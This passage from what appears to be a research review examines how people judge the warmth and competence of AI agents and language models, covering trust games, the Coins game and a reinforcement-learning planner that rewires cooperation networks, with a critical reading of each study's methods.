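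They add that people's interest in a system's incentives may help protect them from harmful systems. This is plausible, but it depends on people knowing the incentives, and customers of a recommender system usually have no honest description of its reward. Participants in Study 7 had such a description of Rho's reward, and their views still barely moved.

### Do language models fit the pattern?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in large language models*, took the same questions to Chinese-speaking users of language models. They asked 207 people for at least three words describing such models, translated the words into English and used the same kind of dictionary. Competence accounted for 38% of the words and warmth for 13%, a much wider gap than in the 2023 studies. (Part of the difference may come from asking for single words instead of sentences.)

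Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for why competence comes first. One is that other people's good intentions benefit us, while their competence mostly benefits them, so we look for good intentions first. A language model is supposed to have no interests of its own, so its competence benefits the user more directly than its friendliness does. The other is that people give more weight to competence in anyone they depend on, such as a boss or a close friend, and users depend on language models to get things done.

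Both explanations fit a chatbot that answers questions, but the first assumes that the system is working for the user. In a mixed-motive game, an agent with its own reward can use its competence against the person, so good intent should again matter more.

Participants talked more about competence than warmth, but they rated language models about as warm as "most people". On seven-point scales, the models scored 5.11 for warmth and people scored 5.06. For competence, the models scored 5.16 and people 4.81. The competent but cold profile of the older game-playing systems therefore doesn't seem to apply to language models. Men rated the models slightly warmer than people, while women rated the two about equally warm.

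In a separate questionnaire with 178 users, competence predicted wanting to keep using a model better than warmth did (standardized coefficients of 0.45 and 0.19), while warmth was the better predictor of liking it (0.41 against 0.27). The second result is partly circular, because the liking scale included questions about whether the model was kind, polite and approachable. The participants also came from the same recruitment batch as those who had supplied the words and compared models with people, so the results are less independent than they appear.

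A study by Wu and colleagues gives further reason to doubt that warmth means the same thing here. They had 219 people rate how well 49 words fit language models, then looked for groups of words whose ratings rose and fell together. They found two, which they labeled competence and warmth. But "patient" and "trustworthy", which the Stereotype Content Model would place under warmth, grouped with "intelligent" and "accurate". Most of the words in the warmth group were unfavorable, such as "depressive", "cunning" and "unstable". Unfavorable words often cluster in questionnaires just because people answer them in a similar way, so this group is weak evidence that people judge language models on warmth.

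Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for trust in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They instructed a chatbot to show low, medium or high warmth and competence, and had 58 people talk to every combination. The table shows how much ratings rose, on seven-point scales, from the lowest level of each trait to the highest.

| Rating | Effect of competence | Effect of warmth |
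|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.31 | 0.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.02 | 0.53 |
| Human-likeness | Not significant | 1.31 |

The researchers changed the chatbot's behavior directly, so this is better causal evidence than a correlation between two ratings. The comparison between the columns is less reliable because the two changes may not be equally large. A chatbot told to be incompetent may be close to useless, whereas one told to be cold still answers the question. The participants were also young, about 21 on average, and most came from a university or the surrounding area.

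"Trust" has two meanings in this literature. People trust a chatbot to be right when they ask it about biology, one of the topics in this experiment, and they trust another player in a social dilemma not to take advantage of them. Competence is the natural basis for the first kind of trust and warmth for the second, so the finding on trust doesn't conflict with the idea that warmth matters for cooperation.

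### Human-like behavior in conversation

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, and McKee has also helped measure the behaviors that create this impression. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, tracks 14 of them. Some are claims the model makes about itself, such as having a childhood, a body or emotions. Others build a relationship with the user, such as showing empathy or telling users that their feelings are legitimate.

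The researchers wrote 120 opening prompts and adapted each to eight situations, such as planning a trip or coping with burnout. A language model then played the user for five turns. This produced 960 conversations with each of four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Three models labeled the replies, and a behavior counted as present if at least two of them found it. (For first-person pronouns, a simple count was enough.)

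All four models behaved similarly. Relationship-building was the most common behavior, followed by the use of first-person pronouns. Human-like behavior was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. The prompts deliberately invited such behavior, with questions like what the model enjoyed as a child, so the frequencies don't describe ordinary use. For nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of the first appearances came after the model's first reply. A survey based on a one-paragraph description, like the stories about Rho, would miss any impressions that build up over a conversation.

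In a check of the method, 1,101 people each talked for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to show either many or few of the behaviors. Those who talked with the version showing many behaviors rated it 4 out of 5 for human-likeness, while the other group rated theirs 3.25. The first group also used more human-like language when describing it in their own words. The behaviors as a whole clearly affect people's impressions. But because the check compared two deliberately different versions, we can't tell from it which behaviors matter or whether people would notice the much smaller differences between ordinary models.

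The evaluation measures human-likeness, not warmth, although empathy and validation are close to what people mean by a warm manner. In the Stereotype Content Model, people infer good intent when the other party's interests match their own. A chatbot can sound warm in its first reply, whatever its developer trained it to pursue. If people take that manner as evidence of shared interests, their judgment of warmth becomes a poor guide to whether they should cooperate.

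Making an AI system more human-like can raise or lower people's willingness to cooperate with it. Cui, Qiao and Liu (2026) ran six studies for *The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Perceived Warmth-Competence of AI and Human-AI Cooperation Intention*. Describing an AI system in human terms, or asking people to imagine it that way, made it seem warmer and in some studies more competent, and these impressions were linked to greater willingness to cooperate. Pictures of human-looking robots had the opposite effect, which depended on how much people felt that such machines threatened human uniqueness. The studies measured only stated willingness to cooperate, not actual cooperation.

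## Experiments in which people play for money with AI agents

In the last of their nine 2023 studies, McKee and colleagues measured cooperation itself. Each of 1,040 participants played two rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a trained agent. In every round, both players started with 10 tokens and chose how many to give to the other, who received five times that number:

reward = 10 − own transfer + 5 × the other player's transfer

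If both players give everything, each gets 50 tokens. If neither gives anything, each keeps 10. If one gives everything and the other gives nothing, the first ends up with nothing and the second gets 60. As in the standard version, a selfish player gives nothing. Tokens were worth a cent each, so nobody could earn more than 60 cents in a round.

### Warmth and giving in a Prisoner's Dilemma

The researchers trained three agents, with SVOs of 0°, 45° and 90°, and gave each participant a description of how closely the agent's rewards matched the participant's own. Participants had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could play. After making their first choice, but before seeing the agent's, they rated its warmth on a five-point scale. The average ratings were 2.26 for low alignment, 2.80 for moderate alignment and 3.08 for high alignment. In Study 7, a similar description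 had barely changed people's views. The comprehension questions probably made the description more effective here, and having money at stake may have too.

Alignment accounted for about 9% of the variation in how warm participants found the agent when they had only read about it, and 31% after they had seen it play two rounds. Participants rated the agent as more competent when it began choosing on its own (3.68) than when they could prompt it with a button (3.36), although the button changed only the timing of its choices.

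People who rated the agent as warmer also gave it more. Each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of giving (the share given divided by the share kept) by 1.16 in the first round and 1.39 in the second. For someone who would otherwise have given 5 tokens, that means giving about 5.4 and 5.8 tokens. Competence had no significant link with giving in the first round and a weaker link than warmth in the second, with an odds ratio of 1.13.

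These links don't show that warmth caused the giving, because people rated the agent after they had chosen. Someone who has just given away eight tokens has a reason to think well of the recipient. By the second rating, participants had also seen both of the agent's transfers, and a generous first transfer could have raised both their second transfer and their rating. The researchers assigned the agents at random, so comparing average transfers to the three agents would better test whether alignment makes people give more, though it wouldn't show that warmth was the reason.

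### The Coins game

Choosing a number of tokens takes no skill, so the game reveals little about competence. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2024) uses a game called Coins, in which an agent can be good or bad at achieving its goals. Two players of different colors move around a small room and pick up coins, each matching one player's color. The table shows what each pickup is worth.

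| Coin | Study 1: collector | Study 1: other player | Studies 2 and 3: collector | Studies 2 and 3: other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector's own color | +1 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| Other player's color | +1 | −2 | +3 | 0 |

A player always gains by picking up a coin. In Study 1, however, when a player takes a coin of the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points, so the pair loses a point overall. The pair does best if each player collects only their own color.

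The researchers added 2 points to every outcome in Studies 2 and 3 because people react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. They say this preserves the dilemma, which is true if the other player would otherwise have reached the coin. Taking it then still gives the collector 1 more point and the other player 3 fewer. But if the other player would never have reached the coin, taking it now leaves the pair 3 points better off instead of 1 point worse off. The change makes selfish play less harmful, particularly with a slow partner.

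Under the weighted-sum formula, two of the four agents were selfish (an SVO of 0°) and two were prosocial (45°). One agent of each kind played normally, while the other took a random action half the time. In training, the selfish agents learned to grab coins of both colors, and their combined score stayed around zero because the gains and losses canceled out. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to leave the other player's coins alone.

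Both settings affected how people rated the agents. In Study 1, people rated the 45° agents 3.52 for warmth and the 0° agents 1.75. They rated the steady agents 3.53 for competence and the error-prone agents 3.00. The same differences appeared in the other two studies.

### Which agents people preferred

In Studies 1 and 2, each participant played 12 one-minute games, meeting each agent three times. They rated the agent after every game, and after every second game they said which of the last two agents they preferred. Study 3 used partner choice instead. Each participant played one game with one agent, then decided whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. All three studies paid participants according to their scores, so the choice in Study 3 could affect their earnings.

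The odds ratios below show how the odds of preferring or staying with an agent changed with each extra point of warmth or competence. The last two columns show how well different information predicted the preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Study 3 used a different version of this measure, so its figures are comparable only with each other.)

| Study | Participants | Preference | Warmth odds ratio | Competence odds ratio | Fit using warmth and competence | Fit using score |
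|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Stated | 2.23 | 0.78 | 0.436 | 0.363 |
| 2 | 99 | Stated | 2.63 | 0.81 | 0.496 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 301 | Revealed | 2.10 | Not significant | 0.242 | 0.101 |

Perceived warmth mattered in every study. In Study 3, a person who had an even chance of staying with an agent would have about a 68% chance if they rated it one point warmer. Warmth remained a significant predictor when the researchers controlled for the participant's score, and a typical difference in warmth mattered more than a typical difference in score.

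The comparison somewhat favors warmth over score, though. The screen showed only the three most recent pickups, with no running total, so participants had to guess how well they were doing. They knew exactly how warm they had just rated the agent, and they may have wanted their next answer to match. Liking an agent could also make it seem warm. The results show that a researcher who looks only at scores will predict people's preferences less well, but they don't show that people would put warmth ahead of money if they could see both clearly.

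Study 3 does provide causal evidence about the agents. Each participant met a randomly chosen agent, and the agent clearly affected whether they stayed. McKee and colleagues add that the close match between stated and revealed preferences suggests that people's answers are more than empty words. However, the match is between groups. No participant both stated a preference and made a choice, so the studies don't show how often a person who says they prefer an agent then chooses it.

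### Why competence counted against an agent

In Studies 1 and 2, people preferred agents that seemed less competent, once warmth was taken into account. The researchers had expected people to like competent agents. In all three studies, people also preferred the error-prone selfish agent to the steady selfish one.

One explanation is the player's self-interest. A selfish agent that plays well takes more of the player's coins, and in Study 1 the player loses 2 points for each coin taken. A selfish agent that moves at random half the time takes fewer, so the player loses fewer points.

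That can't be the whole explanation, because competence still counted against an agent after the researchers controlled for the player's score. McKee and colleagues suggest several other possibilities:

- The pattern may depend on the particular agents. Training them with a wider range of settings would test this.
- People sometimes see an incompetent partner as especially warm, to compensate. The error-prone agents did seem slightly warmer in Studies 1 and 2, though this could just be because the selfish one took fewer coins.
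- The instructions may have made the game seem competitive, so that people took selfishness for skill. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 did rate the selfish agents as more competent than the prosocial ones.

The last explanation seems the most worrying for the method. If participants took "competent" partly to mean "good at beating me", the negative odds ratios are weak evidence of how people would feel about a skilled partner who was on their side. An experiment that varied skill among prosocial agents, in a game where the player clearly benefits from the agent's skill, would be more informative.

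Participants' comments suggest that they cared about more than their scores. They described the selfish agents with anger, and one wanted to delete the program. The prosocial agents often made them feel guilty. McKee and colleagues contrast this guilt with the argument of Karpus and colleagues (2021) that people are keen to exploit benevolent AI. But people can feel guilty about an agent and still exploit it. One participant who felt "kind of bad" about an erratic agent took its coins anyway because it was easy.

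### What preferences leave out

McKee and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely measure people's impressions and preferences. They see partner choice as a stand-in for the decision to adopt an AI system, as when someone tries a self-driving car a few times before deciding whether to give up driving. They also consider training agents directly on people's preferences, as developers already do with language models, but warn that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. In Coins, an agent trained to be chosen might learn to stand aside while the player took everything, and the player might well choose it again even though the two were not cooperating.

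More broadly, the researchers caution that preferences are "not a panacea" and do not solve value alignment. Preferences show how someone feels about an agent they have met, but not what the agent would do in another situation or whether it is good for people who weren't asked. The researchers therefore want developers to work with ethicists and social scientists on values such as autonomy and trustworthiness, which neither scores nor preferences fully capture.

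### Setting warmth by description

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, avoided the problem of ratings that follow choices. Their 400 participants, a representative sample of US residents, played a trust game. Each had 10 tokens and could send some to another player, who received three times the amount and could return any part of it. A participant gains by sending tokens only if the other player returns more than a third of what arrives.

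Before deciding, participants read a short description of the other player, which the researchers varied at random. In the description, the player was either a human or an AI agent, and either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself. The player's skill at the game was listed as either 1 or 10 out of 10.

| Description | Tokens sent to a human | Tokens sent to an AI agent |
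|---|---|---|
| Warm | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Cold | 4.85 | 3.47 |

Describing AI agents as warm rather than cold raised the amount people sent them by 2.85 tokens, about twice the increase for humans. Higher skill raised the average across humans and AI agents by only about 0.7 tokens, from 4.89 to 5.56. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had predicted that competence would matter more than warmth for AI agents.

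Random assignment means that the descriptions caused these differences, though what they changed is less certain. "Wants what's best for you" describes the agent's interests, and is close to saying that the agent will return the money. The skill rating is ambiguous, because being good at this game might mean keeping the tokens. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people respond to an agent's stated goals than it is that warmth generally matters more than competence.

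*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a "machine penalty" in research on cooperation, in which people often cooperate less with a partner identified as artificial. In the trust game, the penalty appeared only when the AI agent was cold. Samson and Zaleskiewicz suggest that people fear AI with goals of its own, but they did not measure that fear. Another possible explanation is that people expect even a self-interested human to have some sense of fairness and return something, but have less reason to expect that from a program described as wanting what is best for itself.

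The stakes were small, at a penny a token, and participants judged a description rather than an agent's behavior. Participants in Study 9 revised their impressions considerably after only two rounds, so a reassuring description may not preserve a good impression of an agent that behaves badly.

### An AI planner for groups of people

An AI system can also affect cooperation without joining the game. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to take the social planner's point of view from the 2020 agenda and recommend who should be connected to whom.

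Groups of 16 people played 15 rounds for money on a network. In each round, a player either cooperated with all their neighbors or defected against all of them. Cooperating cost 0.05 per neighbor and gave each neighbor 0.10, which made the game a social dilemma. After every round, the planner recommended making or breaking links, and players could accept or refuse.

The planner was a graph neural network, which works directly on the connections between people. It learned by trial and error with simulated players, because training with real groups would have taken far too long. The researchers fitted the simulated players to the behavior of people in the comparison groups. They then tested the planner in an experiment with 768 people in 48 groups, where the cooperation rate initially averaged 69.5%.

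| Planner | Groups | Recommendations | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static network | 11 | None | 42.8% |
| Random | 13 | Change a random 30% of possible links | 57.0% |
| Cooperative clustering | 11 | Separate defectors from cooperators, then link cooperators | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | Learned in simulation | 77.7% |

Only the trained planner raised cooperation over the course of the game. Its groups also became relatively rich, with little inequality.

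### A conciliatory strategy

The trained planner almost always recommended linking two cooperators and breaking links between two defectors. Early in the game, it also often recommended linking defectors to cooperators. Later, it did this less and more often recommended breaking such links, which protected the cooperators.

The result was a well-connected core made up almost entirely of cooperators, with most of the defectors around the edge. Defectors had few neighbors, but nearly all of those neighbors cooperated. McKee and colleagues call this approach conciliatory, unlike earlier methods, which tried to cut defectors off from cooperators and make defection unprofitable.

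Under the trained planner, defection stayed profitable. A cooperator with ten neighbors, eight of them cooperating, would receive 0.80 and pay 0.50, for a gain of 0.30. A defector with only four neighbors, all cooperating, would receive 0.40 and pay nothing. In the experiment, defectors' average earnings were likewise never lower than cooperators', so short-term profit can't explain why people kept cooperating. The researchers suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform may have helped, but they did not test either.

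They tested whether the strategy they had identified was enough to explain the planner's success by writing a simple "encouragement" planner, whose recommendations depended only on the players' last choices and the round number. For example, it recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% of the time in the last. With 224 new participants, it worked about as well as the neural network.

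Tests with another 400 people checked whether having many links was enough to sustain cooperation. One planner matched the trained planner's density of links regardless of who had cooperated, and another connected people as densely as it could. Cooperation fell under both, especially steeply under the second. These tests are the most convincing part of the paper because they turn a description of what a neural network did into a rule that other researchers can check.

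The word "conciliatory" could mislead someone who wanted to copy the approach. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) tested simple bots in a similar 30-round game. When the bots' only action was to offer people new links to cooperators, cooperation fell from 69.9% to 31.7%. When their only action was to offer people a chance to cut links to defectors, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. Giving defectors cooperative neighbors also gives those neighbors a defector, which may discourage them. The trained planner seems to have avoided this by limiting how many people each defector could affect and becoming stricter over time.

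The earlier result also makes the comparison with clustering less decisive. McKee and colleagues took their clustering rule from this line of work, but it reached only 61.2% in their experiment, well below the best bots in the 2020 study. The experiments differed in length and in how people could change their links, and the 2020 groups included bots that always cooperated. The trained planner beat one version of clustering, but that doesn't show that conciliation works better than separation in general.

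### Limits and consent

The groups were small and made up of strangers who had passed a test on the rules. McKee and colleagues note that graph neural networks can handle networks with millions of members, but it is an open question whether the strategy would work at that scale. A real community would also have friendships and grudges that a planner couldn't rearrange so easily.

The researchers stress that the planner only makes recommendations, which people can refuse, and they propose that future systems could also let people opt out of dealing with the planner altogether. They ask who should direct and fund such systems, and they call for democratic methods that let affected communities shape the technology, withdraw from it or resist it. These questions are pressing because people can be influenced by a planner they barely notice, and being able to refuse a link is a weak form of consent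 if nobody has explained what the links are for.

McKee and colleagues suggest that a language model could explain the planner's policy to the group. A simpler rule may also help. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), researchers trained a planner to divide a shared pool of resources among people, and it learned to give defectors less for a time. They then used its policy to design a rule that people could understand. The rule performed about as well as the planner, and players preferred it.
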